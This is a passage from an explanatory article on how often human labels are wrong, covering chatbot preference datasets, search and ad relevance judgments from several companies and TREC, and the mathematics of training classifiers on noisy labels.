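The list's "errors" category, at 14% and 24%, covers errors in the responses, which some annotators may miss or forgive. No category covers annotators who did not read the responses. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a coder who looks for a sensible cause of disagreement will usually find one, even if one of the votes was a random click. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

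Annotators could diverge on 39% of pairs without differing much in taste, because one dissenter among the four annotators is enough for a pair to count. If each annotator independently picked the wrong response 12% of the time, about 40% of pairs would show some disagreement, ignoring ties. Random labels are wrong half the time, so that error rate could arise if about 24% of labels were random. The study makes a good case that honest disagreement is common in chatbot data, but it does not measure how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness.

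In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers who gave one overall verdict on each pair agreed 61.65% of the time. Workers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Under the equal-error formula, the apparent corruption ratio fell from 26% to 19% for helpfulness and 21% for safety. Random answers would not agree more often on a narrower question, so some of the original disagreement probably came from workers who weighed helpfulness against safety differently. Agreement may also have risen partly because the narrower questions were easier to answer correctly.

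A small extension of the model shows how much depends on this. Let d be the share of contested pairs, on which careful people split evenly, and let s be the workers' random share. Assume that the researchers never answer at random and that careful raters are always right on the remaining pairs. Agreement is then ½ + ½(1 − d)(1 − s), and for the 63% in Anthropic's data

(1 − d)(1 − s) = 0.26

Any combination that satisfies this equation fits the data equally well:

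| Contested pairs (d) | Workers' random share (s) | Labels for a clearly worse response | How often a worker would repeat an earlier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 37% | 53% |
| 30% | 63% | 22% | 57% |
| 50% | 48% | 12% | 64% |
| 65% | 26% | 4.5% | 78% |
| 74% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The random share of 20–32% estimated from the unanimous pairs best fits the fourth row, where about two-thirds of pairs are contested and only one label in twenty is plainly wrong. That row may overstate the contested share, because attentive people also make mistakes and because Bai and colleagues thought their sample was unusually hard. Still, a careful judge would probably call far fewer than 37% of the labels wrong.

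When developers settle disagreements by majority vote, they remove random clicks but also hide real differences in taste between users. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every individual vote. Newer methods often still assume a single right answer. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues infer one hidden true preference for each pair and estimate each annotator's reliability from how well their votes match it. This can make an attentive annotator with unusual tastes look as unreliable as a careless one.

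### Asking the same rater twice

One test is to ask workers to judge the same pairs again a week later. People with settled tastes will choose the same response, whereas people who clicked at random will often switch. If workers have a firm preference on contested pairs, which is the assumption behind the last column of the table, a repeat rate near 100% would point to honest disagreement and a rate near 53% would point to random answers.

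The test separates stable preferences from unstable ones, but attentive people can have unstable preferences too. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research into this. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many survey respondents, asked the same question months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. He called these answers non-attitudes, because the respondents had no opinion but answered anyway. Later psychologists described constructed preferences, which people form as they answer, using whatever considerations come to mind. In one classic finding, people chose option A over option B but gave B a higher number when asked to rate each.

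According to *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people's ratings of two chatbot responses conflicted with their ranking of the same two in 60% of comparisons. Random choices between two outcomes would conflict only 50% of the time, so the figure probably includes pairs that tied under one method but not the other. Even so, the way a company asks people for their preferences can change which response it records as better.

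Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated items in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, including one person's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer to whether Kanye is a good role model. A reader might find that answer balanced or evasive. Four cases seemed to be failures to do the task properly, and one seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

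These proportions cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they do not show how common inconsistency is. The researchers also assigned causes largely from the content. Someone who gives a greeting 10 points one day and 100 another may have no opinion about greetings or may not be paying attention, and the ratings look the same either way.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the same person's ratings of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. In 70.8% of 281 comparisons, the ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

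Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention cannot easily explain this, because PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks and the rest rated clear-cut prompts sensibly. That is some evidence against inattention, but raters who pass a check can still lose focus later, as the crowd workers in Zhu and Carterette's pilot did. A score of 0 for disabling a reactor's safeguards seems at least as likely to be a slip as an opinion formed on the spot.

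The inconsistency skewed the ratings instead of averaging out. People who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure concerns ratings of single prompts, not choices between two responses. It also doesn't measure the share of labels that are wrong, because a flipped verdict is not necessarily a corrected one. Some verdicts would flip even if the researchers removed the same number of raters at random, because a few votes decide a close majority. But random removal would not be expected to produce the steady shift towards harsher ratings, which suggests that unstable raters can bias a dataset as well as add scatter to it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters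 would improve a reward model.

Preference datasets typically lack the repeated items that such tests need. The researchers suggest repeating about 5% of items as a partial check that adds few labels. For pairwise choices, this would help show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

### Stated reasons and expert review

Asking raters for their reasons can separate mistakes from real disagreements when repeated labels cannot, because a person who read both responses can usually name a difference that matters to them. Yeh and colleagues used their three annotators' written explanations to sort the disagreements in the groups where agreement was low. In 37% of cases, the annotators had different standards for how good a response must be. Different criteria accounted for 29% and matters of taste for 28%. In one example, the user wanted more things to do in San Diego, and one response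 suggested Legoland and the zoo while the other suggested shopping and craft beer. Only 2% of the disagreements came from plain mislabelling.

The contrast with the 64% for unanimously rejected labels is consistent with two different problems. A label that contradicts every other judge is usually a mistake, but careful judges usually have reasons when they disagree with each other. However, these three annotators knew they had to explain each choice, which makes careless answers less likely, so the 2% is weak evidence about crowd workers who only click. Explanations can also be unreliable, since some of Wu's participants justified a response they had not chosen.

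Expert review resolves more disagreements if the experts discuss a pair before settling on an answer. In the summary study, researchers working alone agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Some may have given way to a more confident colleague. If not, most of their disagreements were oversights that a second look could fix, even though they knew the task well and had no reason to rush.

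Zheng and colleagues tried a milder form of review with chatbot answers. When a judge's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the judge GPT-4's verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. The judges called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, and others may have been deference to a well-written argument. In many of the remaining cases, the judges stood by their choice while accepting that the opposite one was reasonable, which a dataset with one label per pair cannot record.

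## How much of the relevance data for search results and advertisements is wrong?

Estimates of the share of wrong relevance labels run from about 6% to 27%, but most of them come from web and product search, because studies of ads seldom test the human labels they rely on. A rater who judges an ad has to guess what a stranger wanted from a few typed words, whereas a rater who compares chatbot responses can read the whole conversation. Where the data allow a check, many of the errors look like misunderstandings that raters share rather than careless clicks.

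### What an ad rater decides

Advertisers bid on keywords, and the search engine chooses which queries match them. Under exact matching, an ad appears only when the query is the same as the keyword. Under broad matching, an ad with the keyword "vacation in Italy" can also appear for "holiday in Europe". Raters decide whether such a match is good enough.

In 2016 Aiello, Arapakis and colleagues, in *The Role of Relevance in Sponsored Search*, described how this worked at Yahoo. The judge saw the query and the ad's title, short text and displayed web address, then picked one of six grades:

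| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Perfect match | The query has one very specific aim, and the ad comes from the official seller or site |
| Highly relevant | The ad should lead to a very useful page |
| Relevant | The topic fits well, but the ad does not quite match the aim of the query |
| Somewhat relevant | The ad will probably lead to a somewhat useful page |
| Barely relevant | The ad promises nothing useful, but the seller may have related products |
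| Irrelevant | The ad has nothing to do with the query, or the seller cannot possibly offer what it claims |

To choose between "highly" and "somewhat" relevant, a judge had to predict how useful the advertiser's page would be, but the instructions forbade opening it. Microsoft split the question into two labels. In the data used in *Learning Fast Matching Models from Weak Annotations* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2019), one label grades the ad's text from 0 to 4 and the other grades the page it links to from 0 to 5.

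Most of Yahoo's 45 judges had a background in linguistics, journalism, psychology or computer science. They did a practice round, discussed it with the researchers, and then labelled at most 300 pairs a day, which allows an average of at least 96 seconds per pair over eight hours. Careless answers were probably rare under these conditions. But only one judge labelled each of the 170,000 pairs, so nobody can calculate an agreement rate.

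Even careful raters may lack the searcher's knowledge. *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) gives examples from product search at eBay. An item called "Grandt Line O Scale (1:48)" fits the query "Grandt O 30", but only a rater who knows model railways will see why. Other queries have no single right answer until the company picks one. Under eBay's guidelines, basketball shoes are irrelevant to the query "basketball", because someone who wants shoes can easily add the word "shoes", while someone who wants a ball would struggle to exclude them.

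### What the ad studies measured

Clicks offer a possible check on ad labels, since they come from the people who typed the queries. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Click and Relevance Relationship for Sponsored Search*, trained a model on human labels with four grades, used it to score 16 million query-ad pairs from 0 to 1, and compared the scores with 85,000 clicks. They corrected the clicks for the ad's position on the page. For a score x, the fitted click rate in percent was

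0.032 + 1.708x − 1.108x²

This gives 0.03% for ads with a score of 0, 0.61% for a score of 0.5, and 0.63% for a score of 1. The labels therefore contained information about what users wanted. But the rates for half-relevant and fully relevant ads are nearly the same, so clicks can't be used to check whether a rater was right to choose "good" over "excellent". Users also click carelessly. Clicks after which the user spent less than five seconds on the advertiser's page were about equally common at every level of relevance.

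At Yahoo, 60% of the ads that judges called highly relevant received no clicks. Among ads with a fairly high click rate, between 1% and 10%, judges called 17% irrelevant. Some of those labels may be mistakes, but people also click on ads out of curiosity, and Aiello and colleagues treated the mismatch as a reason to model relevance separately from clicks. The labels are very unlikely to have been mostly random, because when a model trained on them was used to filter out irrelevant ads in a live test, the click rate on the remaining ads rose by 4.1% for exact matches and 2.7% for broad matches.

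The Microsoft data allow a rough upper limit on random error. Li and colleagues tested their models on about 132,000 pairs that raters had marked relevant and 120,000 that raters had marked irrelevant. Their best model gave the relevant pair the higher score in 85.8% of comparisons between the two groups. Suppose that a share ε of the labels in each group is wrong and that nothing about the query or the ad predicts which ones. A perfect model would succeed whenever both labels are right and half the time when exactly one is wrong, so its success rate would be

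(1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε) = 1 − ε

Since a real model reached 85.8%, ε can be at most about 14%. Even if coin tosses caused every error, at most 28% of the labels could be random. The limit does not cover mistakes that raters share, because a model trained on their labels learns to make the same mistakes.

The same paper found that clicks were a poor replacement for raters. A small model trained on human labels succeeded in 81% of comparisons, while one trained on more than ten times as many clicked pairs succeeded in 72%. The test favoured the first model because human labels also defined success. Li and colleagues then used larger models, which they call weak annotators, to score unlabelled pairs to train the small model. The small model then matched its earlier performance with a fifth of the human labels. Many of the labels were therefore redundant, but this does not show how many were wrong.

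Google's published work concerns unsafe ads. The blogger joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, summarises a Google Research post of the same name from August 2025. A language model first labelled a large pool of examples. The researchers then found clusters where its positive and negative labels overlapped, sent those cases to experts, retrained the model and repeated the process five or six times. After they replaced about 100,000 crowd labels with 250 to 450 expert labels, the larger of their models (3.25 billion parameters) agreed with experts more closely. Its kappa, a measure of agreement, rose by 55–65% in relative terms, so a kappa of 0.30 would become roughly 0.48.

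Part of that gain probably came from cleaner labels, but the experiment also changed which examples the model learned from. Experts also set the standard for judging the models, which favours a model trained on experts' labels. The crowd's error rate therefore cannot be calculated from the improvement.

Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, describe a related Google system for ads that are offensive only next to a particular query, such as a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone searching for "dresses for 8-year-old graduation". Such pairs are so rare that raters lose focus while reviewing many harmless ones. Google took majority votes, tested raters on questions with known answers and had a team review likely mistakes. The quality of the human labels still limited its first model, and larger models often only became more confident in wrong answers. Google also compared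 an AI evaluator with its own subject experts on borderline cases. When the two disagreed, a panel of policy experts sided with the AI more often, so the subject experts' individual labels also contained errors.

These studies show that ad labels are useful but imperfect. The direct comparisons here between a first label and a second opinion are for web pages and products, not ads.

### The same passages, judged again

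*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), the most careful recent comparison, relabelled part of the 2019 TREC Deep Learning collection, which researchers still widely use to compare web search systems. The collection has 43 queries from Bing's logs and uses four grades of relevance. Eight academics who work on search, two per query, judged every passage originally graded 1 or higher and a sample of the irrelevant ones, averaging 1,125 judgements each. They knew that others had already graded the passages but did not see the grades.

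Parry and colleagues define overlap as the number of judgements that annotators have in common, divided by the total. The overlap between the original and new labels was only 0.15. In a similar study published in 2000, Ellen Voorhees found an overlap of 0.36 for news articles. Her annotators chose between only two grades and had a written description of what the searcher wanted, which the 2019 queries lack.

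The number of grades explains much of the difference. When Parry and colleagues merged the four grades into yes or no, overlap rose to 0.45–0.48, higher than in Voorhees's study. The figure of 0.15 may also be wrong. The paper reports four-grade overlaps of 0.12, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.19 for its four groups of annotators, and the same four numbers for kappa. The two measures are unlikely to match in all four groups, so one set is probably a copying error.

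The new annotators agreed with each other far more than with the original labels. Depending on the group, a pair of them gave the same yes-or-no answer on 71–89% of passages and the same grade on 42–63%. They were often stricter than the original annotators, lowering a grade of 2 to 1 or 1 to 0, and random clicking would not produce a shared standard like this. If the two annotators in each pair erred equally often and independently, 6–18% of their yes-or-no labels were wrong. The rate for the whole collection would probably be lower, because the researchers left out most of the irrelevant passages, which are easier to judge. Of the 800 irrelevant passages they rechecked, 13% changed grade, mostly by one step.

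Parry and colleagues asked annotators to write down what they thought each searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a patient's sibling worried about the future. The other, who imagined a reader with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions, rejected nearly every passage. Agreement on this query was close to chance. In other cases, annotators understood the query the same way but applied different rules. For "do goldfish grow", some accepted a passage that answered the question but called the goldfish "it", while others rejected it because it made no sense on its own.

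### Why the ranking of systems survives

Despite all this disagreement, the new labels ranked search systems in nearly the same order as the old ones. Parry and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of systems:

τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in the opposite order)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Mixing original and new labels gave an average τ of 0.897, which means about 5% of pairs swapped order. Using only new labels gave a τ of 0.879, or about 6% of pairs. Voorhees had found 0.890.

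Rankings are stable because each system's score averages many labels. With 43 queries and ten results for each, a score depends on 430 judgements. Suppose 70% of one system's results and 60% of another's are truly relevant, and raters get a random 20% of labels wrong. The measured scores will be about 62% and 56%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, but the better system stays ahead. Two systems also tend to return many of the same passages, and a wrong label on a shared passage affects both scores.

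Small differences between systems' scores are less reliable. According to Goldberg and colleagues, Voorhees observed that systems could swap ranks even when their scores differed by as much as 10%. In Parry and colleagues' study, search systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank the most with the new annotators' labels, and often dropped. The researchers suspect that years of tuning on the same collection have fitted newer systems to the original annotators' opinions. When they scored the new annotators as if they were search systems, the combined human ranking reached 0.81 out of 1, and the leading systems reach 0.78–0.80. Scores on this collection can therefore no longer show whether a system is better or has just learned the original annotators' habits.

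Averaging gives less protection to a classifier trained on the labels, because the classifier has to get individual items right and each label is a separate target. If the dataset contains one verdict per pair, as Yahoo's did, the model learns from either the strict or the lenient reader of the dysarthria query, depending on who happened to get it. Random errors can cancel out over many similar items, but shared errors teach the model the same mistake each time.

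### Second opinions at Walmart and eBay

Product search is closer to advertising, since the rater also compares a query with something for sale. In *Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment in Product Search* (Mehrdad, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2024), raters at Walmart labeled about 66,000 query-product pairs a second time, as relevant, related or irrelevant. A third rater decided when the first two disagreed. The first label differed from the final one in 6.3% of cases.

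That figure slightly understates the error rate because the first label also counts towards the majority. If raters err independently at rate e, the first label differs from the majority with probability of about e(1 − e), so 6.3% implies that e is 6.8%. Comparing labels with the majority also doesn't reveal mistakes that two raters share, and one of the paper's examples may be such a case. For the query "graco 5 in 1 crib mattress", the product labelled relevant is a crib, while a crib mattress is labelled only "related".

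eBay's raters did worse against an expert. They worked full time for an outside company, earned an hourly wage and had detailed instructions. Goldberg and colleagues gave 143 of their labels to an in-house expert. The raters had recognised 43 of the 59 items that the expert found relevant, and 67 of the 84 that the expert found irrelevant. They were therefore wrong on 33 items, or 23%, with a sampling error of about seven points either way.

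Careless clicking cannot explain most of the labels the expert rejected. In a separate sample of 18,900 pairs, three raters all gave the same answer 72.5% of the time. If their errors were independent, each rater would be wrong on about 10% of items, and a majority of three on only 3%. Even if random answers caused all the disagreement, about 20% of answers would be random. The expert rejected far more labels than independent errors would produce, so raters must often have made the same mistake, perhaps because they read the guidelines differently from the expert.

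Such errors distort the scores that companies use to judge their search engines. Let p be the true share of relevant results, r the raters' accuracy on relevant items and n their accuracy on irrelevant ones. The measured share, j, is then

j = pr + (1 − p)(1 − n)

and solving for p gives

p = (j − 1 + n) / (r + n − 1)

Goldberg and colleagues simulated a search engine where 40% of results were relevant. Raters correctly labeled 90% of the relevant results and 80% of the irrelevant ones. On average, they labeled 48% of results as relevant, which is too high because there were more irrelevant results to mislabel and raters mislabeled them more often. Over 10,000 simulated experiments, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true share only 5% of the time. Correcting for the raters' errors raised this to 95%.

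The researchers then applied the correction to real data from eBay, where raters had marked 62.6% of the top three results relevant in one sample and 63.9% in another taken about ten days later. The difference looked statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.011, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 90 attempts. Correcting for the raters' accuracy raised the shares to 80.5% and 82.8%. But the accuracy estimate was rough because it came from only 143 labels, and when the researchers included that uncertainty, the p-value rose to 0.841 and they concluded that the improvement was an illusion.

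That conclusion is too strong. The calculation treats the uncertainty in the two corrected shares as independent, although both use the same 143 labels. If the raters were equally accurate both times, any error in the estimate of their accuracy would move both shares in the same direction, and the p-value would be about 0.02. The improvement disappears only if accuracy may have changed between the samples, which is possible because the outside company might have used different people. The 143 labels were also unusual because only 42% of them were "relevant". With the mix of results in the real data, the same accuracy rates would produce about 26% wrong labels.

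Goldberg and colleagues also examined a 2007 TREC task in which the people who devised the topics, or experts in the field, rechecked other participants' labels. For the results of the two best systems, 22% and 27% of the labels differed. The participants had recognised only 45% and 28% of the documents that the second judges found relevant. The researchers acknowledge that some of these differences are honest disagreement.

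### Relevance labels and chatbot preferences compared

| Data | Basis of the estimate | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart products (Mehrdad and colleagues) | First label against a majority of three | 6–7% |
| Web passages, yes or no (Parry and colleagues) | Agreement between new annotators | 6–18% |
| Microsoft search ads (Li and colleagues) | Success of the best model | At most 14%, excluding shared errors |
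| eBay products (Goldberg and colleagues) | Expert review | 23–26% |
| TREC 2007 documents (Goldberg and colleagues) | Review by topic creators and experts | 22–27% |
| Anthropic's chatbot preferences | Agreement between workers and researchers | 25–37%, or about 5% if most pairs have no right answer |

Relevance labels look somewhat cleaner than preference labels, but random answering may be about equally common in both. The limits on random answering, 20% for eBay and 28% for Microsoft, are close to the 20–32% estimated from the easier pairs in Anthropic's data. Eickhoff and de Vries's relevance job, where 37% of workers were cheaters, suggests that cheap crowd work can be worse than any of these.

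The comparison is rough partly because the scales differ. A preference label has two possible values, and developers can swap the order of the responses so that each value is correct half the time. Relevance scales have up to six grades, and an error of one grade may matter little or may change an item from relevant to irrelevant, depending on where the company sets the cutoff.

An overall error rate can also hide failures on rare classes. In the TREC task, participants gave the correct label about three-quarters of the time but missed most of the relevant documents. The problem is worse for offensive ads, where even a low rate of random clicking can produce more false "offensive" labels than there are offensive ads.

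Missing context also affects relevance labels more than preference labels, because an ad rater may never learn whether someone who searched for "dog day afternoon meaning" was asking about a phrase or the film of that name. Two attentive raters can agree that the searcher meant the phrase and both be wrong, and only the searcher can correct the label.

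## How can a classifier learn from labels that are largely random?

Raters who answer at random favour no particular label, so over many items their votes nearly cancel out, while the votes of raters who judged the items add up. Suppose 1,000 people label the same relevant ad and 600 of them toss a coin. About 300 of those 600 will choose "relevant", and so will the other 400 people, so "relevant" wins by about 700 votes to 300. In practice an item often gets only one label, so a classifier has to pool the votes on similar items. The same arithmetic applies to the pooled votes, so a dataset of mostly random answers can still produce an accurate classifier.

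### Why the right answer stays in the lead

Let η(x) be the probability that a careful judge would call item x relevant. It is close to 1 for an obvious match, close to 0 for an obvious mismatch, and 0.5 for an item that divides careful judges evenly. The best possible classifier, the Bayes classifier, labels x relevant whenever η(x) is above 0.5.

Uniform noise flips every label with the same probability ε. A recorded "relevant" is then either a "relevant" verdict that survived or an "irrelevant" verdict that flipped:

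P(recorded label is "relevant") = (1 − ε)η(x) + ε(1 − η(x)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)η(x)

Subtracting one half from this leaves (1 − 2ε)(η(x) − ½). If ε is below ½, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the recorded probability is on the same side of one half as η(x). With 30% wrong labels, an η of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and an η of 0.4 becomes 0.46. Both are closer to one half but neither has crossed it, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. At ε = ½, every item has a recorded probability of 0.5 and the labels contain no information.

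The argument extends to K possible answers. If a careful judge would give answer k with probability p_k, and a share s of the labels are random, the recorded probability of that answer is

q_k = (1 − s)p_k + s/K

If a share s of the labels is random, each of the K possible answers gets s/K of the labels by chance. This amount is the same for every answer, so it cancels when two answers are compared. On a clear-cut item, the right answer therefore leads every other answer by 1 − s, which is positive as long as s is below 1. On a four-grade relevance scale with 90% random labels, for example, the right grade gets 32.5% of the labels and each wrong grade gets 22.5%. The right grade is still the most common, even though about two-thirds of the labels are wrong.

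*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to neural networks. It proves that certain networks, trained on noisy labels without correction, approach the error rate of the Bayes classifier as the dataset grows, provided the corruption ratio is below (K − 1)/K, which is the same condition as s < 1. The proof combines the ordering of the q_k with earlier theorems that such networks can estimate the recorded probabilities to any desired accuracy, given enough data. Engineers don't need to know ε, because the order of the answers is the same for every ε below the limit.

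The theorem's guarantee holds only for uniform noise and in the limit of unlimited data, and real datasets don't fully meet either condition.

### What the noise costs in data

As ε grows, the lead of the right answer shrinks and chance can more easily hide it. Take n labels on similar, clearly relevant items. The right label leads by n(1 − 2ε) votes on average, while chance typically moves the result by up to about √n votes. For the lead to be c times as large as the chance variation, n(1 − 2ε) must equal c√n, which gives

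n = c²/(1 − 2ε)²

The same factor appears in the general theory of learning from examples. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) starts from a bound in which the number of labels needed grows with the complexity of the classifier and is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε)². *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower limit with the same factor, which holds even for a quantum computer learning from quantum data. A better algorithm therefore can't, in general, avoid needing the extra labels if all it has is labels with this kind of noise.

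When coin tosses cause all the errors in a two-way choice, 1 − 2ε equals 1 − s, so the factor becomes 1/(1 − s)². If engineers could identify and delete the random labels, they would need only 1/(1 − s) times as many labels.

| Wrong labels (ε) | Random share (s) | Labels needed, compared with clean data | Labels needed if engineers could delete the random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1.6 times | 1.25 times |
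| 25% | 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 40% | 80% | 25 times | 5 times |
| 45% | 90% | 100 times | 10 times |

At Walmart's rate of 50 cents a label, 3,000 clean yes-or-no labels would cost $1,500. The same information would cost about $6,000 if a quarter of the labels were wrong, and $37,500 if 40% were. The increase is modest at the error rates estimated for most relevance data. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the cost rises by a little over half, so a company may find it cheaper to buy more labels than to check the ones it has.

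In experiments, extra data can make up for very high rates of label error. *Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) describes a model that learns whether two items are close together. With 45% of the labels wrong, its accuracy approached 100% as the training set grew to 200,000 examples. It helped that the researchers had matched the training method to the type of noise they added.

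### A hundred random labels for every clean one

In the best-known demonstration, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added randomly labelled images to correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for every clean one. At that level, only about 11 in 101 labels were right, compared with 10 by chance. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. A perceptron, the simplest kind of network, got about 40% right.

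Networks tolerated less noise on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, which has photographs of ten kinds of object, a large network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, with five random labels per clean one, the network's top five guesses included the right answer 70% of the time.

The experiment can also be used to check the formula for the number of labels needed. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. The total number of labels therefore rose from about 22,000 to 510,000, a 23-fold increase. The formula predicts an increase of (51/11)², or 21.5-fold.

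Rolnick and colleagues then made some wrong digits more common than others, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the right one. As in the derivation above, the right digit's lead over the most common wrong one mattered more than the share of wrong labels.

Careless raters still matter despite this result. The experiments added random labels to a fixed stock of clean ones, whereas a company with a fixed budget loses a good label each time a rater clicks without looking. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels did more damage than adding wrong ones. Having ten classes also makes the task easier than a yes-or-no choice, because the wrong votes are spread over nine answers. With two classes, 100 random labels per clean one would make 49.5% of the labels wrong and,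 by the formula, require about 10,000 times as much data.

### When the important answer is rare

Uniform noise does more visible damage when one class is much smaller than the other. Suppose 5% of ads are irrelevant, and raters toss a coin for 20% of all labels and get the rest right. They will correctly mark 90% of the irrelevant ads, or 4.5% of all ads. But they will also mark 10% of the relevant ads as irrelevant, or 9.5% of all ads. They therefore mark 14% of ads as irrelevant, and only 32% of those labels are correct.

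The best classifier is still the same, since the proof applies to each item separately and does not depend on how common each class is. An ad that is 60% likely to be irrelevant gets a recorded probability of 58%, still above one half. The trouble starts when a company uses a cutoff other than one half, as it may do to catch harmful ads. In this example, an ad with a true probability η of being irrelevant has a recorded probability of

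0.1 + 0.8η

To block ads that are at least 30% likely to be irrelevant, engineers would have to set the cutoff at 34%. A cutoff of 30% would block every ad that is more than 25% likely to be irrelevant. A cutoff of 10% would block all ads, because even a perfect match has a 10% recorded probability of being irrelevant.

Engineers can convert between the two scales if they know the random share, but they may not be able to infer it from the labels. If raters mark 14% of ads as irrelevant, it could be that 5% are irrelevant and a fifth of the labels are coin tosses, or that 14% are irrelevant and every rater was careful. The problem gets worse if raters err at different rates on relevant and irrelevant ads. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that without knowing these rates, engineers can learn the best classifier only if there are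 two equally common classes. Uniform noise is an exception because engineers who know the noise is uniform also know that the two rates are equal.

Label noise distorts probabilities more easily than rankings. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that noisy labels preserve the order of items, from most to least likely to be relevant, under many kinds of noise, including some that depend on the item and its correct label. A company that reviews the 5% of ads with the worst scores therefore needs to know less about its raters than one that blocks every ad above a fixed probability of being bad.

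Random labels also make a good classifier look bad in tests. A perfect classifier that flags exactly the 5% of ads that are irrelevant will catch only 32% of the ads that raters marked irrelevant. Anyone who trusted the test labels would conclude that it misses about two-thirds of the irrelevant ads.

### Learning the pattern first and the mistakes later

A large network can fail even when the noise is uniform, because it has enough capacity to memorise individual labels. This usually happens late in training because of how the loss weights each example. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the recorded label's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier currently gives that label.

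Raters might mistakenly mark 20 of 100 similar relevant ads as irrelevant. The classifier starts by giving each answer 50%. The 80 correct labels pull it towards "relevant" with a combined force of 40 (80 × 0.5), and the 20 wrong ones pull it towards "irrelevant" with a force of 10 (20 × 0.5), so it moves quickly towards "relevant". Once it gives "relevant" 80%, the forces balance at 16 (80 × 0.2 and 20 × 0.8). A classifier that can't tell the ads apart stays at 80%, so it answers "relevant" for all 100, which is correct.

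But a large network can usually find a detail in each of the 20 mislabelled ads, such as an unusual brand name, that sets it apart. It can then reduce the loss further by learning these exceptions one by one. When a new ad has a similar detail, the network may wrongly classify it as irrelevant. In experiments that Priebe and colleagues review, correct labels likewise dominated the early updates and wrong labels the later ones.

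Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, measured how much this matters for text. They took BERT, a Google language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and trained it further on noisy labels for two tasks. One was to sort 108,000 news items from the AG-News collection into four topics. The other was to decide whether an IMDB film review was positive or negative, with about 21,000 reviews for training. They compared stopping early with training until the loss stopped falling.

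| Task | Wrong labels | Random share | Accuracy if stopped early | Accuracy if trained to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0% | 0% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| News topics | 40% | 53% | 92.4% | 84.5% |
| News topics | 60% | 80% | 89.5% | 61.6% |
| News topics | 70% | 93% | 85.5% | 43.8% |
| Film reviews | 0% | 0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Film reviews | 20% | 40% | 92.1% | 86.3% |
| Film reviews | 40% | 80% | 85.9% | 65.1% |
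| Film reviews | 45% | 90% | 80.1% | 59.0% |

The film reviews are the better guide to yes-or-no relevance labels. Even with 40% random answers, BERT lost two points of accuracy if the researchers stopped training in time and almost eight if they did not. At the highest noise levels, a model trained to the end was not much more accurate than its training labels. Methods designed to handle noisy labels raised the best accuracy by less than four points over stopping early.

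To decide when to stop, engineers test the model regularly on a validation set, a group of labelled items that they keep out of training. Zhu and colleagues used a validation set with the same share of wrong labels as the training data, since a company with careless raters may have no clean one. This works for the same reason as the training itself. On a two-way task, a model that is right on a share a of the items will agree with noisy validation labels at a rate of

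ε + (1 − 2ε)a

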